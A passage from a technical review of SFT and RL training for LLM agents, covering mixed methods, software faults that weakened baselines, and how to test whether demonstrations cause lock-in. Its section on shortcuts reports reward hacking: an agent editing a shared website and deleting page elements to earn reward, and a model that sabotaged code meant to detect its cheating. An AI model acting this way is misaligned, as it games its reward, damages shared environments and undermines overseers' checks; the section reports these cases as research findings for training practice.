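At μ = 1 the model only imitates demonstrations, and at μ = 0 it learns only from reward. SFT followed by RL is the special case where μ stays at 1 and then drops to 0. Alternating methods such as ReLIFT repeatedly raise and lower μ, while CHORD lowers it gradually. The two losses can produce updates of very different sizes, so a μ of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the learning comes from demonstrations.

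When Zhang and colleagues used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its maths accuracy fell for the first few epochs, rose above its starting level, and then slipped again. They wanted a gradual change to RL because a trainer could otherwise switch too early, while accuracy is still down, or too late, when the model is over-trained.

Lowering μ gradually didn't remove the dip, and the model still took on the expert's long-winded style. CHORD therefore also gives each demonstrated token a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. The weight is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so training concentrates on tokens with intermediate probabilities. As with PriFT, this weighting could be a poor fit for an agent that has to learn an unfamiliar command format.

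In its own paper, CHORD beats SFT followed by RL on maths and single-turn tool calls. That result depends on how well the SFT model was trained, which turned out to be a problem for several similar methods.

### Two software faults

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (April 2026), Limozin and colleagues traced much of the apparent advantage of mixing the stages to two faults in popular training software.

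The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of long demonstrations often doesn't fit in a processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which applies the update, in the computer's ordinary memory. A change made in September 2024 broke this mode without causing a crash, so the fault was easy to miss. The optimizer received only the first micro-batch's gradients. If the software split 64 demonstrations into eight micro-batches, the update used only eight of them.

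The smaller fault was in OpenRLHF, another training library, which averaged the SFT loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. The loss should count every token equally, but if one small batch has 1,000 tokens and another has 4,000, this method counts each token in the first four times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults separately and retrained the SFT model three times for each version. The scores below are averages over five maths tests and one general-knowledge test.

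| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 |
| Optimizer repaired | 53.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 |
| verl, a separate training library | 53.8 |

The repaired software's results agree with verl's, which is good evidence that the repair is right. The mixed methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimizer fault weakened only the SFT models they were compared with.

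How well the faults explain a weak baseline varies by paper. LUFFY used the affected software, and Prefix-RFT took its baselines from LUFFY. ReLIFT hasn't released its settings but used a library that can have the optimizer fault, and HPT gives few details of its SFT, so the faults are a likely but unconfirmed explanation for both. SRFT had a different problem. It used a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. With those settings in working software, SFT scored 48.3 instead of 53.8.

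### SFT followed by RL, with the faults corrected

Limozin and colleagues then compared a properly trained sequence with the five mixed methods other than CHORD. All used the same 46,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B columns average six maths tests and three out-of-distribution tests, which cover science and general knowledge rather than maths. The Llama-3.1-8B column averages five maths tests.

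| Method | Source of score | Qwen, maths | Qwen, out of distribution | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | New runs, three seeds | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | New runs, three seeds | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | Rerun, one seed | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | Rerun, one seed | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | Its own paper | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | Its own paper | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
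| HPT | Its own paper | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

The sequence led the best mixed method by 3.8 points with Qwen and 22.2 with Llama. LUFFY's rerun scored lower than its published 50.1, but even 50.1 is well below 57.0. The copied Llama scores come from runs with a simpler prompt, which might explain part of the gap but probably not most of it, because LUFFY and ReLIFT were rerun with the same prompt as the sequence and still trailed by 28 points or more.

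SRFT's published score remained the highest on the out-of-distribution tests. About three quarters of its lead over the sequence came from GPQA, a small set of hard science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the sequence scored 40.6. Without a rerun of SRFT, it's hard to tell whether the lead is real or comes from differences in how the two teams ran the tests.

#### Why the sequence did better

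Llama was pretrained on much less maths than Qwen. During mixed training it rarely solved any problems at first, so the RL part had few correct solutions to reinforce. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, its reward on the training problems never rose above 30% in 500 steps. When RL came after SFT, the reward started at about 60% and kept improving.

Training in sequence also used more expert text, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. Three epochs over 46,000 demonstrations amount to about 138,000 solutions, while LUFFY used 64,000 in its 500 steps and ReLIFT's SFT updates used fewer than 9,000. A longer run of LUFFY, or a version with more demonstrations per group, might have narrowed the gap on Llama.

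The best sequential run did not save compute either. By the paper's formula, its 500 RL steps would take over 100 exaFLOPs on top of 24 for SFT, for a total of about twice LUFFY's 66.5. A shorter version with only 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate is a fairer comparison. It took 36.3 exaFLOPs in total, compared with 87.6 for ReLIFT, and still scored 55.6 on maths with Qwen.

These results undermine the claim that the five methods beat SFT followed by RL in maths, and their developers don't appear to have published a reply. The results are much weaker evidence about agents, because every problem had a single written answer, good demonstrations were plentiful, and the models had no more than 8 billion parameters. Limozin and colleagues also note that they never tried mixed training after a proper SFT stage, which could still help.

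### Later comparisons

Weak baselines are still in use. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer mixed method in October without citing the corrected results from six months earlier. MOER starts the model's attempt from part of an expert solution and shortens that part as training goes on. If the model's continuation is wrong, MOER substitutes the full expert solution, so it never trains the model to imitate a failed attempt.

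With the same Qwen model, training data and six maths tests, MOER scored 49.1 and SFT followed by RL scored 48.2. The 48.2 baseline is almost nine points below the corrected one, and the corrected SFT model beats MOER even without RL. The two known faults may not fully explain the gap between the baselines, because MOER's SFT model did worse than even the version Limozin and colleagues trained with both faults on all five maths tests that appear in both papers' SFT results.

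Scores for the mixed methods also vary a lot between papers. Prefix-RFT scored 51.8 in its own paper but 44.3 when Zhong and colleagues reran it, and LUFFY has scored 50.1, 48.4 and 46.3 in three different papers. These differences are larger than most of the gains reported for new methods, so a one- or two-point lead in a mixed method's own paper is a poor reason to choose it.

The comparisons within *MOER* are still useful because one team ran them all, and they suggest that carelessly mixing demonstrations with RL can be worse than leaving one of them out. Simply adding an SFT loss to GRPO scored 40.1, below either SFT or RL alone. Using partial solutions without replacing the failed continuations made training collapse.

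*Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of whether to run the stages in sequence or mix them, although it replaces SFT with on-policy distillation. In this method, a teacher model scores every token of the student's own answers. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and every method got the same total number of steps.

| Training | Logic puzzles, pass@1 | Maths, pass@1 |
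|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 49.4% | 28.4% |
| Distillation alone | 53.9% | 31.0% |
| Both, with a fixed weight on the teacher | 62.8% | 29.0% |
| Both, with a falling weight on the teacher | 68.9% | 30.0% |
| 60 steps of distillation, then RL | 80.6% | 31.8% |

The falling weight resembles CHORD's μ, but an abrupt switch worked better on all three kinds of logic puzzle. In maths, the switch was statistically tied with the three strongest alternatives. Li and colleagues attribute the result to coverage. Distillation raised pass@32 on the puzzles from 33% to 95%, which gave RL many more successes to reinforce. When distillation and RL were applied together, they pushed some of the same parameters in conflicting directions.

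This supports separate stages, but the student was already learning from its own attempts during distillation, so the result could differ with off-policy demonstrations. Also, none of the tasks involved an environment.

### Mixed training of multi-turn agents

The best evidence for mixing comes from agents that analyse data. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about spreadsheets and databases by writing and running code in up to ten rounds. Their method, DataMind, starts with ordinary SFT on 11,707 demonstrations, then uses a combined loss like CHORD's, with the SFT weight falling from 0.9 to 0.05. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter model's average success on three benchmarks.

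| Training | pass@1 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| SFT alone | 62.5% | 73.7% |
| SFT, then RL | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| SFT, then the combined loss | 68.1% | 79.1% |

The combined loss added 4.7 points over the usual sequence and made training more stable. Qiao and colleagues write that RL alone and SFT followed by RL both collapsed easily, so the team had to run many trials and pick a good checkpoint.

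In exploratory runs without the initial SFT, they compared several weights for the SFT loss. With no SFT loss, the reward fell almost from the start. A constant weight of 0.2 helped for a while before the agent collapsed. With a high constant weight, the agent's entropy dropped and it got stuck in the teacher's patterns. Training stayed stable throughout only when the weight decreased over time. An agent that has drifted into unfamiliar situations may benefit from being pulled back towards working behaviour early on and then left to explore.

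The result has two weaknesses as evidence for mixing. The combined run imitated the demonstrations for longer than the sequential run, so some of its gain could come from extra SFT. The initial SFT also ran in LLaMA-Factory, which had the averaging fault and could have had the optimizer fault, depending on settings the paper doesn't state. Both runs would have started from the same weakened model, but only the combined run kept imitating the demonstrations, in software without the optimizer fault, so it could have repaired some of the damage. Repeating the experiment with corrected SFT, and with an extra epoch of SFT before the ordinary RL run, would show how much of the 4.7 points comes from mixing.

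#### Starting an episode partway through

A prefix method is harder to apply to an agent than to a maths solver, because the environment has to be in the right state as well. In *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) replay a teacher's actions up to a chosen turn, then let the student continue from there. They discard the starting point if the environment's responses don't match the recording. One teacher episode can supply up to three starting points, which suits a team with few demonstrations.

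Their method, Prefix-GRPO, also trains the student on the teacher's actions before the handover. They tested it with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on TextCraft's crafting tasks, BabyAI's simple grid worlds, and ALFWorld's household tasks. Each cell gives the average success rate over eight attempts, then pass@8.

| Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 83.9% / 91.0% | 84.4% / 97.8% | 38.6% / 75.5% |
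| GRPO alone | 64.9% / 82.8% | 93.5% / 96.7% | 63.6% / 87.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 86.6% / 93.9% | 94.9% / 97.8% | 74.3% / 90.5% |
| Prefix-GRPO | 81.6% / 96.0% | 94.3% / 100% | 70.3% / 94.5% |

SFT followed by GRPO was more reliable than Prefix-GRPO on a single attempt, by four or five points in two of the three environments. Prefix-GRPO solved more tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), but SFT followed by other RL algorithms matched it on TextCraft and came within one task out of 90 on BabyAI and two out of 200 on ALFWorld. Most of these results come from single runs, so leads of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

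Training on the teacher's actions was essential to the method. When Wang and colleagues replayed those actions only to set up the environment, success on TextCraft fell from 81.6% to 66.3%, about the same as with GRPO alone. If the replay always leaves the student with the keycard in hand, the student may get better at opening the chest without learning to pick up the keycard.

For multi-turn tool use, *PACT* (2026) instead uses expert episodes to guide both SFT and RL but hides them from the agent during its own attempts. The agent therefore practises under test conditions, and the environment doesn't need to support replay.

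The DataMind and Prefix-GRPO results support different conclusions partly because the two methods mix imitation and RL at different times. DataMind adds the combined loss after a full SFT stage, a case that the corrected maths comparison did not settle. Prefix-GRPO replaces the usual sequence with a single RL procedure, and that sequence performed well in the comparison. For an agent, it therefore makes more sense to keep the initial SFT and consider some imitation during RL than to drop the SFT stage.

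### What recent model reports disclose

Several agent projects from 2026 still run the two stages in order. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter agent built on Qwen3.5 first learns through SFT to format tool calls correctly, then learns through RL when to use a tool, how to recover from errors and when to stop. The RL stage takes only a few training steps and reuses a small dataset.

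In *ExecCritic* (2026), an agent that writes tests for software bugs had a success rate of 39.6% after SFT and 62.2% after RL. The gain from more demonstrations had already started to level off, and the RL run began from a model trained on 5,000 teacher episodes. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026), an agent for scientific research, also uses RL as its second stage, with one pass over 839 tasks and eight attempts at each, or about 6,700 episodes.

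Other reports describe the data without giving a usable split between SFT and RL. *WEFT* (2026) uses Kimi K3, a much larger model, to generate SFT episodes for its tool-using agents, with up to four tries per turn, and also trains 8- and 14-billion-parameter models with GRPO. *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists RL environments for coding, search and more than 150 kinds of simulated API. Readers can't tell from the number of environments how many episodes the agent played in them, or how much the developers spent on SFT first.

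DataMind comes closer to a full account. Its RL stage ran for about 350 steps, with 32 tasks per step and four attempts per task. That is roughly 45,000 episodes, or about four for each demonstration. But the teacher made at least three attempts at every question to produce one demonstration, so it must have generated at least 35,000 episodes. Including the teacher's attempts, the two stages used fairly similar numbers of episodes.

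The fact that these projects run SFT before RL is also weak evidence that this order is best. Developers may choose it because it is simple, their software supports it, and it lets them inspect the SFT model before paying for RL.

### Trying a mixed stage

The software needs checking before any comparison. One check is to compute the gradient for the same batch of demonstrations twice, once whole and once split into micro-batches. The two results should match apart from rounding. The demonstrations should vary in length, or the averaging fault won't show up. If the optimizer runs in ordinary memory, the check has to compare the gradients after their transfer to the optimizer, because the larger fault occurred during that transfer.

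SFT followed by RL is the natural first run. If the agent improves steadily, there is little reason to add a second loss and another weight to tune. Mixing the two makes more sense when RL repeatedly collapses after a sound SFT stage, or when the agent still never succeeds on many tasks that have demonstrations. If RL collapses, the trainer can add an SFT loss with a weight that falls during training, as DataMind does. If the problem is tasks without successes, HPT's rule of imitating only on failed tasks is simpler and avoids disturbing behaviour that already works.

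To test whether mixing helps, the trainer should start a sequential run and a mixed run from the same SFT checkpoint and give them the same number of RL episodes. Before RL, the sequential run should also get extra SFT equal to the imitation the mixed run receives during RL. Both methods need several seeds and the same amount of tuning. The trainer should also report how many runs failed, since the main benefit of mixing for agents may be that fewer runs collapse.

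## Testing whether the prior helped the agent generalise or fixed its habits

A rising reward on the training tasks doesn't show what an agent learned from its demonstrations. Suppose a household agent learns from a teacher who always searches the kitchen first. If most of the objects in training are in the kitchen, the agent earns good rewards and keeps the habit. The weakness appears only in a house where the objects are somewhere else. RL corrects some of these habits but not others, so a trainer needs to know which ones are likely to survive and how to look for them.

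### Two ways a habit survives RL

RL only reinforces actions that the agent tries. Suppose the best route through a task takes three unusual commands, and after SFT the agent has a 5% chance of choosing each one. It then takes that route about once in 8,000 attempts. Over 100 passes with eight attempts each, it has only about a 10% chance of taking the route at least once. If the chance for each command were 20%, the agent would take the route about six times in those 800 attempts. Training on other tasks can shift these chances, because all tasks share the same parameters, but RL can't reinforce the route directly until the agent has taken it.

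The KL penalty can preserve a habit even when the agent does sample the alternative. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as mainly a way to keep training stable, but it also changes which policy is optimal. For a single task, let R(y) be the average reward for taking route y. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

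where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A route's final probability is therefore proportional to its prior probability times exp(reward/β). To derive this, take the derivative of the objective with respect to π(y), which is R(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − β. At the optimum it must be the same for every route, since otherwise moving probability from one route to another would improve the objective.

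If a habitual route succeeds 80% of the time and a better route always succeeds, their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. With β at 0.1, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of choosing the better route by e², or about 7.4.

| Better route's share before RL | After RL, β = 0.1 | After RL, β = 0.05 | After RL, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% | almost 100% |

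If the agent starts with a 1% chance of taking the other route and β is 0.1, it ends up taking the habitual route 93% of the time, and its success rate levels off at about 81%. More training won't help, because this is the best policy under the penalised objective. Someone watching the reward curve could easily conclude that it levelled off because the task is hard.

If two routes earn the same reward, reinforcement learning doesn't change the agent's odds of choosing one over the other. If the teacher took twelve steps for a task that needs only four, the agent has no incentive to switch to the shorter route unless shorter solutions earn more.

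The formula assumes that RL reaches the optimum and can set the probabilities for each task separately, and neither assumption holds in real training. It also doesn't apply to agents trained without a KL penalty, such as the web agents of Vattikonda and colleagues. In those runs, a habit survives mainly because the agent rarely samples anything else.

### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

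Much of the debate about habits goes back to an experiment by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and changed a rule in each task for the test. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task set in real cities, the model answered with compass directions in training and with "left" or "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

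After an initial round of SFT, the model got either PPO or more SFT, with equal compute. The table shows the share of card games won and the share of correct navigation steps under the new rule.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

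A score of 1.3% is so low that the model was probably still naming compass directions when the prompt asked for left or right, which is a clear case of a fixed habit. But the gains from RL on the card game are small, so RL hardly taught the model to play under the new rule either.

RL also failed with either no SFT or far too much. Without SFT, the model's answers rambled so much that the scorer couldn't grade them. When RL started from a heavily over-trained checkpoint, the model kept applying the old rule afterwards. This is unsurprising, because every training game used the old rule and so rewarded the habit.

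The number of chances to revise an answer also mattered. A checker told the model what was wrong with each answer and let it try again. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with up to ten rounds of checking, and by 0.5 points with a single round and the same compute.

#### Abilities that SFT loses and RL restores

Chu and colleagues compared RL with the end of a long SFT run. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the card game but tested the model throughout SFT and started PPO from many checkpoints. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early, at checkpoint 140, and then declined, while accuracy under the old rule kept improving. The loss on unseen games with the old rule also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting did not reveal the decline under the new rule.

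RL recovered some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200. At those points the model won roughly 40–80% of games under the old rule, which gave PPO a reasonable balance of successes and failures. RL seldom exceeded the early SFT peak under the new rule.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained on maths and tested on other abilities, including science, following instructions and truthfulness.

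| Model | Best during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

RL recovered about 85% of the lost performance in the larger model and 36% in the smaller one. Measuring against the peak slightly understates the recovery, because the peak is the highest of many scores and is partly due to luck. Still, the results undermine the idea that RL is a general source of new abilities, since in these experiments it mostly repaired damage from SFT that had gone on too long.

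To find which weight changes caused the loss of ability, they split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. Restoring the strengths from the early peak had almost no effect. Restoring the directions in the first ten and last five layers of the Llama model recovered much of the lost ability, but restoring directions had little effect on Qwen, so the explanation may not apply to all models.

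#### Replies that blame the demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute much of the apparent memorisation to fixed prompts. If every training prompt says that face cards count as 10, a model can ignore the sentence and still get every answer right. When they varied the instructions during SFT, the model learned to follow new ones. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations also helped on harder tasks, and SFT with both changes matched or beat RL on their benchmarks.

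*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations contained no long reasoning, and that another influential comparison trained for only a few epochs. Many studies also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is a different question from whether its new ones generalise.

In the maths experiment where SFT matched RL once both had the same number of attempts, Hou and colleagues also examined the variety of the solutions. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often to answer questions outside maths. With one solution per problem, the best mixture took 70% of its solutions from a copy of the student that had already been through RL and 30% from a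 larger model. With the full number of attempts, a 90:10 mixture generalised better than RL. Both mixtures still require running RL first, because most of their data comes from the RL-trained copy.

Some of the scores in that experiment probably measure answer format more than knowledge. After SFT on one solution per problem from the larger model, the student scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, while the RL model scored 45.7%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the scorer most likely couldn't find an answer in much of the student's output. The same problem could make an agent look as if it had failed to generalise when it had only picked up the teacher's way of phrasing commands.

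The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SFT before RL helps only under some conditions. It cites evidence that SFT helps weak base models most and can harm strong ones.

### Transfer between agent tasks

Nearly all of that dispute concerns single answers. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between four multi-turn environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (a science laboratory) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO in one environment, tested it in the other three, and ran each experiment with three seeds.

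In their early experiments, success in the other environments fell as RL went on, so RL can narrow an agent too. One model was warm-started with SFT on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own episodes from ALFWorld and WebShop. It kept its ability in those environments when RL took place elsewhere. But it lost more in environments that the SFT data didn't cover, and Sokoban was the only one of the four missing from that data. Demonstrations can therefore protect the tasks they include at the expense of others.

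Similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Training on Sokoban, a box puzzle, helped more in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, although ALFWorld is much more like SciWorld's laboratory. Training transferred best from environments that gave the agent a lot of information to sift through and required long plans. Adding small amounts of irrelevant detail to the observations improved transfer, and so did having the agent reason in writing before each action.

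#### From easy TextWorld games to harder ones

Wang and Ammanabrolu measured transfer within one environment, TextWorld. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter agent by PPO, without demonstrations, on different kinds of game: the small and large games from the budget experiment, and games with four times as many rooms as the small ones, four times as many objects, or both.

| Trained on | More objects | More rooms | More of both | Large |
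|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Small games | 40% | 51% | 27% | 12% |
| More rooms | 50% | 68% | 51% | 21% |
| More objects | 54% | 27% | 27% | 13% |
| Half more rooms, half more objects | 41% | 52% | 34% | 17% |

Games with more rooms were the best training by a clear margin. An agent trained on them solved 51% of the games with more rooms and more objects, the same share as an agent trained on those games directly. Learning to explore seems to carry over to cluttered rooms, but practice with clutter doesn't help much with finding the way. Transfer was weakest to the large games, whose solutions are twice as long. Agents trained on other games scored at most 21% on them, compared with 59% after training on large games.

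Mixing the two variants did worse than using more rooms alone in every column, so variety doesn't always help. On ALFWorld, where the agent had a brief warm start, variety helped a lot. RL on four other types of household task raised success on picking up and placing objects from 44% to 82%, while RL on that task itself raised it to only 63%. These results probably come from single training runs, and differences of about ten points could be chance.

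The TextWorld table shows how well RL transfers without a task prior, so it can't show what a prior adds. For comparison, SFT on 100 small-game demonstrations solved 55% of the large games without any RL. If SFT only memorised and RL generalised, RL should have solved more of the large games than SFT, not fewer.

### What RL can undo

If SFT teaches outright mistakes, RL may be able to remove them almost completely. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted six kinds of error, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, into worked solutions to GSM8K's school maths problems. They let each error carry through to the end of the solution, though in some versions they corrupted only the reasoning or only the final answer. They varied the type, position and share of the errors to make 361 training sets, including one without errors. They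 trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each set, then gave each resulting model the same GRPO training.

The scores below are for at least one correct answer in two attempts.

| Demonstrations | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| All correct | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| All corrupted, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight format examples, correct sums | – | 60.9% |
| Eight format examples, wrong sums | – | 69.3% |

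The model trained on the worst set got only about 0.04% of its answers right. RL still brought every version to within two points of the model trained on correct solutions.

The conditions favoured recovery because the corrupted solutions kept the right format, wrong answers received no reward, and attempts took little compute. The RL settings allowed 40,000 steps with eight attempts each, or 320,000 attempts. Even a model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts would succeed about 64 times. DeepSWE's whole run on software tasks used only about 100,000 episodes. The KL penalty was also weak. With β at 0.01 and a reward gap of 1 between right and wrong answers, the formula multiplies the prior odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰, so the prior has practically no influence on the optimum.

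A habit that succeeds 80% of the time is much harder to remove than one that always fails, because RL rewards it in most attempts. The experiment is therefore reassuring about errors in demonstrations, but it provides little evidence about a teacher's mediocre but workable habits.

The last row of the table may be a sign of lock-in. The format examples were three-line additions, such as 26 + 760, with no useful reasoning. Nearly all of the twelve models that started from these examples finished ahead of all 361 that started from full solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that the full solutions narrowed what the model explored in RL. But the models that started from full solutions also trained on thousands of examples instead of a few hundred at most, so the amount of SFT could be the cause, and lost plasticity would produce much the same result. Individual scores also look noisy, since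 a model trained on eight wrong sums scored eight points higher than one trained on eight correct sums, for no good reason.

Accuracy after SFT did not correlate with accuracy after RL, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 361 final scores varied very little. The study also used only one small model and one set of easy problems.

### What multi-turn RL improves

Removing wrong answers is only part of what an agent needs from RL. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked at which decisions get better. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four multi-turn tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, writing code with test feedback, calling tools, and querying databases. Their main measure extends pass@k to include a turn limit:

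$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = \Pr\big[\text{at least one of } K \text{ attempts succeeds within } T \text{ turns}\big]$$

The RL models solved more tasks than the untrained ones at every number of attempts tested, whereas in *DeepSeekMath* RL didn't raise pass@k on maths. However, the RL models' advantage depended on having enough turns. The table gives the share of tasks the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts, first with a quarter of the normal turn limit and then with all of it.

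| Task | Normal limit | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 70 turns | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
| Code | 10 turns | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| Tool calls | 24 turns | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| Databases | 10 turns | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO was no better than no training on any task, and it was clearly worse on code.

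To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in the same situations and scored 16 possible next actions from each. They scored moves on the lake by their exact calculated value and actions in code by the share of tests passed. The RL model chose better than the other model in only 43% of situations on the lake and 47% in code. After a forced mistake, it chose better in 66% on the lake and 67% in code. It also succeeded more often after the mistake, 51% of the time against 39% on the lake and 39% against 23% in code. RL had mainly taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which takes additional turns.

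A likelihood analysis on terminal tasks is consistent with this. The untrained model assigned only slightly lower probability to the RL model's individual actions than to its own, but complete successful episodes were far more likely under the RL model. Part of that gap is automatic, because a model usually gives high probability to episodes it produced itself. The rest can come from small changes compounding. Doubling the probability of each of ten correct actions makes the whole sequence about 1,000 times more likely, even if the untrained model could already take every one of them. RL can therefore achieve a lot while staying close to the actions its prior already allows.

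Varying the turn limit during training was a simple improvement. Zhu and colleagues gave each task a random limit between 10% and 100% of the normal one and told the agent how many turns it had left. In tests with a quarter of the normal turns, this scored an average of 7.5 points higher than ordinary RL across three algorithms and both model sizes. It made little difference in tests with the full limit.

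A tight turn limit also restricts what an agent can learn. On small TextWorld games, Wang and Ammanabrolu's trained agent reached 55% success with a limit of six turns and 88% with 16, although the best solution takes four. The longer limit also gave the untrained agent more chances, but its success rose only from 5% to 17%.

None of Zhu and colleagues' agents started from demonstrations of the tasks. An agent that has copied a flawless teacher might make good use of a few turns but recover badly from mistakes, and RL could then teach it to recover. However, a very confident agent might make too few mistakes in training to learn this. Both are guesses, but they are easy enough to test.

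### Shortcuts and reward hacking

Agents trained with RL can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. During extended training on WorkArena, one of Vattikonda and colleagues' agents, which had to order hardware through a company catalogue, edited the site's homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The change persisted between sessions, so later agents found an altered site and failed for reasons unrelated to their own training. Other agents created or deleted page elements to save clicks.

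Such a shortcut might come from a demonstration or from the agent's own exploration. Restoring the site after every episode stops one agent's changes from affecting another, and removing unnecessary administrator rights prevents many of these shortcuts.

What a model learns before RL can make reward hacking more likely. In an experiment Anthropic described in November 2025, researchers trained a model on documents explaining ways to cheat in coding environments, then ran RL in such environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to cheat during RL and then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in those tasks largely prevented the misbehaviour in other tests, although the model still cheated.

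RL can't reinforce a cheat that the model never tries, but even a description of the cheat may be enough for the model to try it and for RL to reinforce it. Demonstrations that contain a shortcut could plausibly have the same effect, so the trainer should search them for actions that earn a reward without completing the task.

### A test plan

The basic test is to run the same RL on the untrained model and the warm-started model, then compare them on tasks that differ from the training tasks in several ways.

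1. Use three starting points: the untrained model, the warm start, and a model fine-tuned on a handful of examples that show only the command format. Many agents get nowhere without demonstrations, and a run that never starts can't reveal whether the demonstrations caused lock-in. The format-only model is a fairer comparison in that case.
2. Keep the tasks, the number of episodes and the algorithm identical. Leave out the KL penalty in the main comparison, because it would pull each agent back towards a different model. Since the best RL settings depend on the amount of SFT, also give each starting point the same small number of tuning trials.
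3. Run at least three seeds per starting point, and five if possible. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two averages has to exceed about 11 points with three seeds, or 7 with five, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
4. Test on held-out goals, held-out tasks and harder tasks, and report them separately. Include some tasks where the teacher's usual route no longer works, such as a game with a locked door on the familiar path.
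5. Run 16 attempts per task and report both pass@1 and pass@16. Repeat a sample of the tests with a quarter of the turns, and another sample that begins just after a forced mistake.
6. Measure the variety of successful solutions, as described below.
7. Take all these measurements before RL as well as after it. Otherwise, a weakness that SFT caused and RL partly repaired will look like one that RL caused.

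To measure variety, group the successful episodes by the route they take, such as the order of rooms visited or tools used. If a share s_i of the successes uses route i, the chance that two random successes differ is

$$V = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

The chance that two independent runs take different routes is 0.5 when two routes are equally common and 0.18 when they are split 90:10. This comparison works only on tasks that both agents can solve, because failed runs have no solution routes to compare. Low variety does no harm when a task has only one sensible route, so it matters mainly when the agent also fails on tasks where its usual route is blocked.

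| Result after RL | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The warm start leads on held-out goals, held-out tasks and harder tasks, with pass@16 at least as high | The demonstrations helped the agent generalise |
| The warm start learns faster, but all agents finish level | The demonstrations saved RL episodes and did no lasting harm |
| The warm start leads on held-out goals but trails on held-out or harder tasks | Lock-in to the training tasks |
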